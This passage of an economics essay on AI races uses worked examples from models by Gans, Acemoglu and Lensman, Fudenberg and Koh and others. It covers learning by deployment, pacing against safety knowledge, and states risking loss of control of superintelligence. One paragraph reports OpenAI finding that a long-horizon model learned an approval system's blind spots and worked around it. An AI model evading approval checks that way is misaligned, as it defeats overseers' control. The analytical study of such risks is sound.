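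Without the chance to learn, use would pay only up to 25 percent. Between 25 and 40 percent, society expects to lose in the first period and accepts the loss as the price of finding out. At 30 percent, for example, it expects to lose 0.2 at first and gain 0.7 later. For a regulator who gives the second period a weight of δ, the limit is (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his expression for the payoff gives a plus.)

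If people cannot stop using the technology, the discovery comes too late to help. Early use is then worth 2 × (1 − 4q), and the limit falls to 25 percent.

The limits change again if laboratory tests reveal the truth during the first period without anyone using the technology. A regulator who waits can then expect 1 − q in the second period. If use is reversible, the regulator learns the same thing by waiting as by using the technology, so early use makes sense only if the first period is worthwhile on its own, which holds for q up to 25 percent. If use is irreversible, early use is better than waiting only if 2 − 8q exceeds 1 − q, which requires q to be below one in seven, or about 14 percent.

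The table shows the highest chance of harm at which early use pays.

| How people discover the harm | They can stop using the technology | They cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using it | 40 percent | 25 percent |
| By testing it while they wait | 25 percent | 14 percent |

When use is irreversible, a regulator does better if it can start small. At a 25 percent chance of harm, full early use and no use are both worth zero on average. The regulator could instead allow use at half scale, then expand if nothing goes wrong and stay at half scale if harm appears. The expected benefit and damage would cancel out in the first period, but the second would be worth about 0.19. If the regulator can choose any scale, some early use is worthwhile up to about a 29 percent chance of harm, though full early use is best only up to 14 percent. This fits Gans's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), which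 favours more small-scale experiments over a pause while people can still limit the damage.

Gans thinks laboratory tests can find a product's direct effects but may miss what happens as people change their behaviour in response to it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess unless people actually use the technology.

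### Why another model favours waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend slow adoption. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one and can spread to every sector of the economy, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors already using it cannot switch back. People learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology, and each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming.

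In their example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 percent. If it is disastrous, this becomes clear after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using it then cannot stop. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 percent. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, their formula implies that only about 3 percent of sectors should have adopted the new one by then. The share rises to 29 percent after 30 years and reaches 100 percent after a little over 40. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

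Acemoglu and Lensman find that a more promising technology should spread more slowly when its potential damage exceeds its benefits. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The faster growth it brings also makes the distant future more valuable, so society loses little from a short delay compared with what it would lose in a disaster it cannot undo. When the potential damage is small, they find that faster growth justifies faster adoption.

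Gans traces his disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman to how people learn about the danger. If they learn simply as time passes, early users take a risk for knowledge they could have gained by waiting. If they learn only by using the technology, they would know nothing more after 20 years without use, and the chance of disaster would still be 20 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the danger, and they suggest later research on experiments in a few sectors.

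Neither Gans nor Acemoglu and Lensman show that a race produces the right amount of early use. Gans models a regulator who cares about everyone, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman also study private firms, which adopt too quickly because they count only part of the damage. Firms may also start in the wrong places. For example, disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for the platforms. A regulator who wanted to limit harm while learning would start in the sectors where failure does the least damage, and Acemoglu and Lensman show that restricting the technology to such sectors at first can be better than letting firms choose.

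### Letting a rival fail first

A firm can also learn from another firm's early use of a technology. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) uses this example to introduce a model in which new equipment is either good for all firms or bad for all firms, and none of them knows which. Every firm sees the others' choices and results. In the simplest version, good equipment never breaks down, so a single breakdown proves that the equipment is bad.

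With the numbers Keller and Rady use for their diagrams, a firm on its own would try the equipment as long as the chance of it being bad was below 40 percent. Two firms acting for their joint benefit would try it up to 50 percent, because each learns from the other's experience. But when each acts for itself, both use the equipment fully only up to 33 percent. Above that, each partly holds back, hoping to learn from the other.

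The two firms don't stop altogether until the chance reaches about 46 percent, higher than the limit for a lone firm. When no harm occurs for a while, both firms become more optimistic, so a firm that takes some risk now can encourage its rival to experiment more later. Rivals who watch each other can therefore be more willing than a lone firm to begin, but less willing to commit fully.

The two-period example shows more simply why a firm might wait. Suppose two firms face the reversible technology, with a benefit of 1, a damage of 4 and a 35 percent chance that it is harmful. A firm that tries it expects to lose 0.4 in the first period and gain 0.65 in the second, for a total of 0.25. If its rival tries it instead, the firm can wait, see the result and expect to gain 0.65 without the first-period loss. If both wait, they learn nothing and gain nothing. Each firm therefore wants the other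 to go first. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, there is about a 38 percent chance that neither tries the technology, although both would gain if one did.

A prize for arriving first gives firms a reason not to wait for a rival to test the technology. Suppose a firm that starts one period late loses part of its later profit if the technology proves safe. If the chance of harm is 35 percent, waiting is still better as long as the late firm loses less than about 62 percent of that profit. If the chance is 30 percent, the loss must be below 29 percent. Waiting is therefore better when the chance of harm is high enough and a latecomer can largely catch up. Keller and Rady's model has no such prize, so it applies more easily to aircraft batteries than to a market that goes mostly to the first firm to enter.

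They also assume that a breakdown hurts only the firm that has it. If the harm spreads, a firm that waits is still exposed. In the same example at 35 percent, if a bystander suffers more than 29 percent of the damage that a user suffers, joining in is better than waiting while a rival goes ahead, even with no prize for being first. If one disaster would ruin everyone equally, waiting offers no protection from a rival's disaster.

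Learning from a rival is also harder when a firm cannot see what the rival is doing. Horner, in work with Alessandro Bonatti on public breakdowns, points out that people often observe how well others do rather than what they do. A rival's technology may have caused no accidents because it is safe or because it has hardly been used.

### The case for gradual release

OpenAI calls its version of this argument iterative deployment, meaning that it releases a series of systems and learns from each before it builds the next. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's explanation that it once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. In that case, developers could only practise for the moment and treat weaker systems with more caution than their apparent power warranted. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, so it believes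 that the way to make the next one safe is "to learn from the current system". It adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

OpenAI gives its handling of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as an example of the older approach. It feared misuse, so it at first withheld the full model and released a smaller version. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI now considers this "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees, arguing that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already iterative deployment. He and OpenAI therefore disagree more about how much caution each step needs than about whether to learn from use.

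OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides more recent evidence. During limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time, the company saw new kinds of failure that its evaluations had missed. According to OpenAI, such a model can learn the blind spots of an approval system and work around it to reach its goal. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access and concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

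This is good evidence that tests before release can miss failures that use reveals. It is weaker evidence for wide public release, because OpenAI found these failures while only a limited group inside the company was using the model, and could switch off their access. In Gans's model, early use is most beneficial under those conditions. OpenAI also earns money by releasing its models, so it would have reason to prefer this argument even if a slower approach were safer.

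### What early use can miss

Some harms appear only after people have used a technology for a long time. In the two-period example with reversible use, if the harm from a harmful technology becomes visible in the first period only half the time, the limit for early use falls from 40 percent to about 31. If the harm is never visible that early, the limit falls to 25 percent, the same as if nobody could learn. Users who expect quick warnings may also mistake a quiet period for evidence of safety, but ten years without trouble are no such evidence if a harm takes 20 years to build up.

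People may also be unable to undo the harm once they discover it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might find it impossible to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students' education. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, because early use of a technology reveals its harms but also builds habits that make those harms hard to reverse.

A race can make a harm irreversible even when a single developer could have stopped it, because each firm can withdraw only its own product. Gans also warns that market pressure can concentrate research on a few designs, so that if one proves harmful, no good alternative is ready. He recommends public funding for designs that companies neglect.

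Small trials may miss harms that depend on scale. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but changes behaviour more broadly after its release. This supports his view that laboratories cannot find everything, but it weakens the case for starting small. In the earlier example of irreversible use, half-scale use was worth about 0.19 because it had a 50 percent chance of revealing the harm. If the harm appears only at full scale, half-scale use cannot reveal it and the gain disappears.

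The same problem arises when developers use one system to learn about a more capable one. If new kinds of failure appear as capability grows, a good record with earlier systems may not carry over to later ones. OpenAI's long-running model is a small example.

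## The view that a danger shared by all rivals restrains them

On the fifth account, rivals who see a danger in time will hold back, because a disaster would ruin them too. Self-interest is enough if each believes that it would lose more from a disaster than it could gain by going further, and that its restraint will not let another rival win.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with Hassabis in January 2026 that a pause by every competitor would be better, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh use a model to ask why rivals who want to stop together might fail to.

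### When firms stop for good

In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops can never restart, but it keeps earning money from the technology it has. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard depends on the more advanced technology and disappears once both firms have stopped.

A firm considering one more small step compares the rate at which progress raises all its future profits with the hazard, the rate at which it risks losing them all. If each period of progress raises profits at a rate of 80 percent and the hazard is 50 percent, the step is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile once the hazard reaches 80 percent.

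Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the more advanced technology always stops between two levels. The lower level is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival stays at its starting level. The upper level is where a firm would stop if it assumed its rival would advance no further. Such a firm overestimates what it can gain from moving ahead, so the danger must be high if even it would stop.

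No firm goes past the upper point, because a firm can stop there without being left behind. Its rival sees it stop and stops too, since the rival would gain nothing from another step even if the first firm never moved again.

In one of the paper's examples, better technology raises profits at a rate of 30 percent a period, and winning customers from an equally advanced rival adds another 50 percentage points. The hazard starts at 20 percent a period and grows at a rate of 40 percent. The table follows from these settings, which are illustrations rather than estimates. The last row adds a mistake that the paper does not cover.

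| How the firms decide when to stop | Periods before stopping | Hazard at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a monopolist would | 1.9 | 43 percent a period | 44 percent |
| Treating the rival as frozen | 3.5 | 80 percent a period | 78 percent |
| Treating the rival as frozen, and believing the hazard is half its true level | 5.2 | 160 percent a period | 97 percent |

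(A hazard can exceed 100 percent a period because it is a rate. At 160 percent, a disaster would come after about 0.6 of a period on average.)

The firms in this example do restrain each other, but even with perfect knowledge they can accept a 78 percent chance of disaster before they stop, because profits grow so fast as they advance.

### Slow news and distrust

A firm that stops first falls behind if its rival is slow to notice, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. Each firm would therefore rather stop second. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and a disaster is then certain to happen eventually.

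In their numerical example, endless racing is an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to learn that its rival has stopped. The hazard there is 100 percent a period, so a continuing race ends in disaster after one period on average. Stopping together is worth 10 periods of current profit to each firm, and racing forever is worth about 1.2. A firm that stops while its rival never notices gets about 0.7. Stopping first therefore risks a loss of less than 0.5 for a possible gain of almost 9.

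Distrust weakens restraint more. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks its rival may be an irrational type that never stops, and news of a stop takes two periods on average to arrive. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is an endless race. Between 9 and 17 percent, racing forever and stopping at once are both equilibria. Above 17 percent, being the first to stop becomes worthwhile. If each firm thinks its rival has a 50 percent chance of being rational, two rational firms have at most about a 4 percent chance of racing forever.

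Faster news can make a race more likely when trust is low. At a trust level of about 8 percent, rational firms can still stop together if news takes more than 2.3 periods to arrive. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race, because each loses little by continuing until it confirms that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only when news takes less than 0.6 periods.

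A rational rival could behave like the irrational type if it underestimated the danger. In this example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a period, so a rational firm that believed the hazard was below 50 percent would never stop either. A firm can therefore trust its rival to stop only if it trusts both the rival's rationality and the rival's judgement of the danger.

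### Keeping pace with safety

Stopping for good is an extreme form of restraint. In September 2026 Amodei called for a milder form, pacing, which means slowing development so that capability does not outrun safety knowledge. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down in this way without government intervention.

In this model, firms can choose any speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. A firm at full speed adds one unit of capability a year. Safety knowledge sets a capability threshold that rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1. The hazard is zero while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold and positive while it is above. If the firms pause above the threshold, the danger lasts until safety knowledge catches up.

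Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it by β, so when both advance together, each firm's profit grows by α − β per unit. Suppose both firms start at the safety threshold, discount future profits at a rate r, and face a constant hazard h above the threshold.

If both firms pace, their capability grows at speed g and their profits grow at g(α − β), with no risk. As a multiple of current yearly profit, this is worth

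1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow at α − β. But they receive those profits only if they survive, so the hazard works like extra discounting. Racing is worth

1 / (r + h − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when r − g(α − β) is no larger than r + h − (α − β), which simplifies to

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms get from racing. If safety advances at half the firms' full speed (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.10 a year, the cutoff is 5 percent a year.

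Below this cutoff, firms cannot keep pacing forever in equilibrium. Either firm could race alone and earn at least what it would get if both raced, since a slower rival only helps its profits. Above the cutoff, each firm would rather both paced than both raced, but it might still race if its rival did. A leading firm that slows down alone gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α a year to avoid the hazard for a while. With α at 0.20 and β at 0.10, the second cutoff is therefore 10 percent a year.

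| Hazard above the safety threshold | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent a year | Race |
| From 5 to 10 percent a year | Race or pace |
| Above 10 percent a year | Pace |

The pattern resembles the simple two-firm game, where mutual care became possible once the risk passed 50 percent. In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. Firms that start far above the threshold may keep racing even when the hazard is high, because safety would take too long to catch up.

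Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent, because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop a system internally and deploy it after a fixed lag, so that rivals see only old progress. A firm that secretly races builds up a lead before anyone notices, and keeps it even if its rival then races too. Suppose the firms in the example discount the future at 12 percent a year. At a hazard of 6 percent, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is less than about three years. At 8 percent the limit is about 11 years, and above 10 percent there is no limit. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could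 shorten the lag by reporting progress before release.

### When firms misjudge the hazard

Firms in both models know the hazard, but the same formulas show what happens if they are wrong about it.

Suppose the true hazard above the safety threshold is 8 percent a year, but both firms believe it is 3 percent. If the discount rate is still 12 percent, the payoffs, in years of current profit, are as follows.

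| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year, as the firms believe | 20 | 14.3 |
| 8 percent a year, the truth | 10 | 14.3 |

The firms race because they expect 20 rather than 14.3, but racing is worth only 10. They put the chance of disaster over ten years at about 26 percent, but the true figure is 55 percent. They share the danger and have good reason to avoid it, but it doesn't restrain them because they underestimate it.

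As in the two-firm game, one firm's mistake is enough to start the race, because 8 percent is below the second cutoff and its better-informed rival does best to race too. If the firms had known the truth, they could have paced, though they might still have raced because they didn't trust each other.

Honest uncertainty also favours racing, as it did in Gan's model. If the firms think 3 and 8 percent are equally likely, their average estimate of 5.5 percent is above the cutoff, but racing is still worth 15 on average, more than the 14.3 from pacing.

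Experience does not correct the error quickly either. If the firms race for ten years without a disaster, the probability they assign to the hazard being 8 percent falls from 50 to about 38 percent. They therefore become more confident even if the hazard really is 8 percent.

Firms must also know where the safety threshold is. If they place it too high, they may carefully keep to a limit that is already dangerous. At a constant hazard of 8 percent, this is worth only 6.7 years of current profit, less than the 10 from racing, because the firms grow slowly and still face the danger. This example assumes that the hazard jumps to 8 percent as soon as the firms cross the threshold. If it rose gradually, a small mistake about the threshold would do less harm.

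### Whether states would hold back

*The Manhattan Trap* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) usually assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are rational and understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions and argues that the race is therefore self-defeating.

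A state that saw its rival approaching such an advantage would have reason to attack before the rival gained it. A system that could defeat the world's armies would also be a disaster for its makers if they lost control of it. They would be most likely to lose control if its abilities improved suddenly, and the paper argues that a decisive advantage would require such a jump, since rivals could otherwise keep up. Finally, the few people who controlled the system could use it to overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

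Because of these dangers, the paper describes the race as a trust dilemma. In its illustration, two states that hold back get 10 each and two that race get 1 each. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. (The printed table swaps these last two payoffs, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect. The paper also predicts that the data centres needed for such a project would be hard to hide.

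In another of its examples, a less encouraging one, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers losing control and a Chinese superintelligence equally bad, it goes ahead. This fits the first account, in which rivals see the danger and accept it. The United States would hold back only if inspections or an agreement brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent.

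Roussel and colleagues find that trust is the main obstacle in only one of the four situations in their model. Three of these are the race, the game of trust and the clear case for stopping. In the fourth, the leader pauses, but the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and races. More trust would not solve the problem in that situation, or in the race, where both states fear falling behind more than they fear disaster.

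Roussel and colleagues also report critics' argument that a moratorium is unrealistic. The American Enterprise Institute, for instance, warned that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to a plan by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. They reply that a pause could still serve each state's interest if both were afraid enough of losing control, and they believe this fear is growing. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

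But these figures mostly measure the opinions of experts and the public, while governments decide whether to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader can believe that winning would bring great benefits without believing that the technology is dangerous, whereas *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that a well-informed state recognizes both.

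Rendall and colleagues also oppose a race, but they doubt that states would start a war to prevent one. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. They would then be less likely to attack a rival's project, but also more likely to underrate the danger of their own. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues don't rule out war, since the United States risked one over Cuba in 1962. They think a state would be especially likely to take the risk if it saw that its rival's AI was already improving itself very rapidly.

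States may also disagree about who is ahead. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two states could each believe they were winning and so see no reason to hold back.

### Restraint against a danger that is smaller than it looks

Rivals can also hold back because they overestimate the danger. If the true hazard is 3 percent and both firms believe it is 8, they may pace and get 14.3 years of current profit each instead of the 20 that racing would have brought, a loss of about 29 percent. Firms that make the opposite mistake, racing at 8 percent because they believe it is 3, lose 30 percent of what pacing would have brought them. The two errors are almost equally bad for the firms. Outsiders would also miss the benefits of faster progress in the first case and share in any disaster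 in the second.

Exaggerating the danger can help firms when the true hazard is in the middle range. If the hazard is 8 percent but firms believe it is 12, they would not race in equilibrium, so they would pace and get 14.3 each. If they knew the true hazard, they might race and get 10 each. In this example, overrating the danger costs the firms money only if the true hazard is below 5 percent.

People who think the danger is overrated may argue that nobody can describe it. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply answers the claim that the danger must be small but does not show that it is large enough to justify stopping.

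Needless restraint is easier to correct if firms that stop can later resume. In *Racing to Ruin*, they cannot resume, so firms that overrate the hazard give up all later progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can speed up as soon as they learn that the hazard is low. But while they stay at the safety threshold, they get no experience of what lies above it, so they would have to learn that the hazard is low from tests or research. Firms that underrate the hazard get that experience, but may discover their mistake only when a disaster ends their business.

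## Does knowing more make a race safer?

Firms that underestimate a technology's dangers may race when they could have moved more slowly. Whether knowing more would slow them down depends on what they learn. A firm can learn how capable its rival is, how to make the technology safe, or how dangerous the technology is, and each kind of knowledge affects the race differently.

### Learning how capable the rival is

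Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the least risk when none of them knows anyone's capability. But in their model the highest score always wins, and real research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the rest of that model but add luck to a race between two states. If a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety level s, state i beats state j with probability

e^(m × kᵢ) / (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ)),

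where m is decisiveness. When m is 1, a state that leads by half a unit of performance wins about 62 percent of the time. When m is 6, it wins about 95 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the better performer always wins. As before, the winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose both states know both capabilities, enmity is 1, and the leader wins with probability P. If the leader raises its safety, s, by a small amount ε, each win is worth ε more, so its expected gain is εP. But its chance of winning falls by εmP(1 − P), where m is decisiveness, and each win is worth s. The gain equals the loss when s = 1/(m(1 − P)), so the leader chooses that level of safety. By the same reasoning, the laggard chooses 1/(mP). Both levels are capped at 1. When the states are equally capable, P is one half and both choose 2/m, so at a decisiveness of 6 their safety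 is one third and the risk of disaster is 67 percent.

The table gives the risk for other cases.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Decisiveness of 3 | Decisiveness of 6 | Decisiveness of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 percent | 67 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.5 | 25 percent | 52 percent | 59 percent |
| 1 | 12 percent | 19 percent | 14 percent |

States compete less when they discover they are far apart, because the laggard has little chance of winning and the leader has time to be careful. If they discover they are close, they take less care over safety, because a small sacrifice of it could win the race.

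If each state knows only its own capability, it has to prepare for every rival it might face. A weak state assumes it is probably behind and takes few precautions. A strong state takes more, even if its rival is just as strong. In the paper's main example, where capabilities range up to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous just above that. When luck matters a lot, even evenly matched states gain little by taking fewer precautions, so learning that they are close adds little danger.

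The harm from openness also depends on how widely capabilities vary. When decisiveness is unlimited, the risk in this example is about 49 percent with or without openness, but openness clearly raised the risk in the earlier race, where capabilities ranged up to 2.

States that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. In the example with unlimited decisiveness, the states that know neither face a risk of 20 percent. Each is as likely to be ahead as behind, so neither knows whether cutting corners would help it. This result is hard to turn into advice, because a state that runs a research programme will learn something about its own capability.

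Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these results with four historical cases. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check this claim. Believing it was far behind, it built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. In the race to launch a satellite, by contrast, the Soviet Union openly showed what it could do. The Americans had given their programme low priority, but after Sputnik they hurried and launched a satellite less than four months later.

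In the other two cases, states stayed out of a race. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not provoke any rival into copying it. Argentina and Brazil could see how far ahead the nuclear powers were and chose not to compete. With only one case for each combination of open or secret capabilities and a large or small gap, the paper can illustrate its theory but not test it. The missile case also fits the theory poorly, because much of the American response was part of an ordinary arms race rather than a technology race.

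Racers also learn whether the technology will work at all, and this can raise decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments could see a route to a bomb. The United States accepted more risk and sharply increased its spending, which reached 0.4 percent of national income by 1944. In this account, the project became more dangerous partly because the scientists understood it better. A false belief that success is near could have the same effect, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about a technology can make a race riskier.

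The main model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in many races the loser also tests dangerous systems. If the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally, each state bears the whole burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. In the example where neither state knows its capability, this raises the risk of disaster from 20 to 56 percent.

Information about a rival's conduct can affect a race differently from information about its capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to hold back when they can quickly see that a rival has slowed down. But an inspector who confirms that a rival has paused may also reveal that it is close behind, which would tempt the leader to hurry. The best inspection would therefore show what a rival is doing while revealing as little as possible about what it could do. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model,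 states cannot decide how much to reveal, so the question of which facts they would choose to disclose remains open.

### Learning how to make the technology safe

Knowledge about safety seems more likely to help, but racers can respond to it by taking more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better.

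Each state understands the technology at level 1, 2 or 3, and may move up a level at the end of each period. In every period it can wait, deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, or, once it reaches level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The strongest version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is safe and always works, so the race ends without a disaster if either state reaches it. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by its enmity, which is below 1.

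In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, each state has a 25 percent chance of moving up each period, and the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk each time a state tries it. One state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. The table shows how the risk from the strongest version changes what the states do. Where the model has more than one equilibrium, the table shows the safest.

| Risk from deploying the strongest version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
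|---|---|---|
| 22 percent | Both wait, and deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4 percent |
| 18 percent | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both deploy the strongest version if the laggard catches up | 9 percent |
| 16 percent | Both deploy the strongest version they have | 17 percent |
| 6 percent | Both deploy the strongest version they have | 6 percent |

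If engineers cut the risk of each deployment from 22 to 16 percent, the race would become four times as dangerous, because racers would respond to the lower risk by acting more boldly. This effect, called risk compensation, would outweigh the improvement. Even a cut to 6 percent would leave the race slightly more dangerous than before.

When enmity is high, by contrast, states are willing to deploy a dangerous version anyway, so making that version safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk. Safety research therefore helps most when rivals are already reckless, and it may do harm when fear is holding them back.

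The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a small safety improvement until they have a larger one, or work on making a weaker version of the technology safe so that states choose it instead. Withholding small improvements can delay larger ones, which often come from other researchers reading about the small ones and building on them. A researcher who holds back a finding also cannot know how soon the next will come.

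Risk compensation also depends on what states believe, since it is a problem for those that know the danger well enough to have been holding back. If the true risk from the strongest version stays at 22 percent but both states come to think it is 16, they deploy it at once, and the chance of a disaster rises from 4 to about 24 percent. False reassurance is therefore worse than a real but modest improvement. But if states already underrate the danger and are deploying the strongest version, reduced caution doesn't offset the benefit of better engineering. Cutting the true risk from 22 to 6 percent would then cut the chance of disaster from 24 to 6 percent.

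### The laggard who cuts corners

A state that is behind usually also knows less about safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, such a state is most dangerous when it hates to lose and is close enough to hope to win.

Another of the paper's illustrations shows why. In it, the laggard has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys the only version it has. If it caught up with the leader, it could deploy something equally powerful with a 13 percent chance of winning and only a 1 percent chance of disaster. But states have only a 1 percent chance of moving up a level of knowledge each period, so the laggard cannot expect to catch up soon.

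When enmity is 0.9, the laggard gambles and the race ends in disaster about 41 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent if the two states were level. When enmity is 0.3, the laggard waits, and the risk is about 7 percent whether or not the states are level. A laggard with almost no chance of winning also waits, however high its enmity.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' public case, by contrast, evenly matched states take the most risk. The two models treat catching up differently. In theirs, a state that catches up could win the race by sacrificing a little safety. In the other, it has also learned how to get the same performance at less risk. Which model fits a field better depends on whether experience teaches developers about safety as well as performance.

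The difference matters when deciding whether to share safety knowledge with a rival, because helping a desperate laggard catch up could make it more careful, while helping one that had given up could bring it back into the race. The draft warns against using the model as a general argument for widening or narrowing the gap between great powers, and notes that reducing enmity never raises the risk in its results. Its main results still hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, when no level of knowledge is completely safe, and when more than two states compete. But in all these versions, the states know the exact probability of disaster before they deploy anything.

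### Learning where the danger begins

Experiments on climate cooperation have tested what happens when people know that a danger exists but not where it begins. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups decide how much to contribute to prevent a disaster that would cost every member money. A group avoided the disaster if its total contributions reached a threshold. Groups that knew the exact threshold usually reached it, while groups that knew only a wide range of possible thresholds failed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made much less difference. In a 2014 follow-up, they varied the width of the range and found that groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow enough.

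An example with different numbers shows why the range matters. Ten people can each contribute up to 20 units. Each unit reduces the contributor's payoff by 1, and everyone loses 30 if the group's total falls below a threshold. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 100 and each person plans to give 10. Nobody wants to give one unit less, because that would save them 1 but lose them 30.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150, holding back one unit raises the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. The person who holds back saves 1 and loses an expected 0.3, so everyone wants to hold back, even though the group as a whole loses an expected 3 for each missing unit. If the range is narrower than 30 units, one unit changes the chance of disaster enough to be worth giving. With a range from 90 to 110, for example, a person who holds back one unit saves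 1 but loses an expected 1.5.

In the earlier game between two firms, uncertainty about the danger did not change their choices, because only the average risk mattered. Here uncertainty does change behaviour, even though the average threshold is 100 in every case. When the threshold is known, the last contribution is decisive, but uncertainty spreads the danger over a range of possible thresholds, so each person's restraint seems to achieve little.

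Unlike racers, the players in these contribution games give up money rather than speed, win no prize for getting ahead, and cannot lose control of the future to a careless player by being careful. Still, a race can have a similar threshold. In Polborn's model, disaster strikes once any player crosses a point whose location nobody knows. If all the players knew exactly where it was, they would stop just short of it, since crossing it would mean certain disaster for them too. The risk would fall to zero even though the prize and the rivalry had not changed.

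Learning about the danger helps most in this case, which requires a sharp threshold that racers can locate precisely before they reach it. If the danger rises gradually, racers who understand it perfectly must still choose how much of it to accept. Barrett and Dannenberg also told their players that a threshold existed and roughly how much they would lose by crossing it, whereas developers of a new technology may have to discover even that.

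### A race with the odds on the screen

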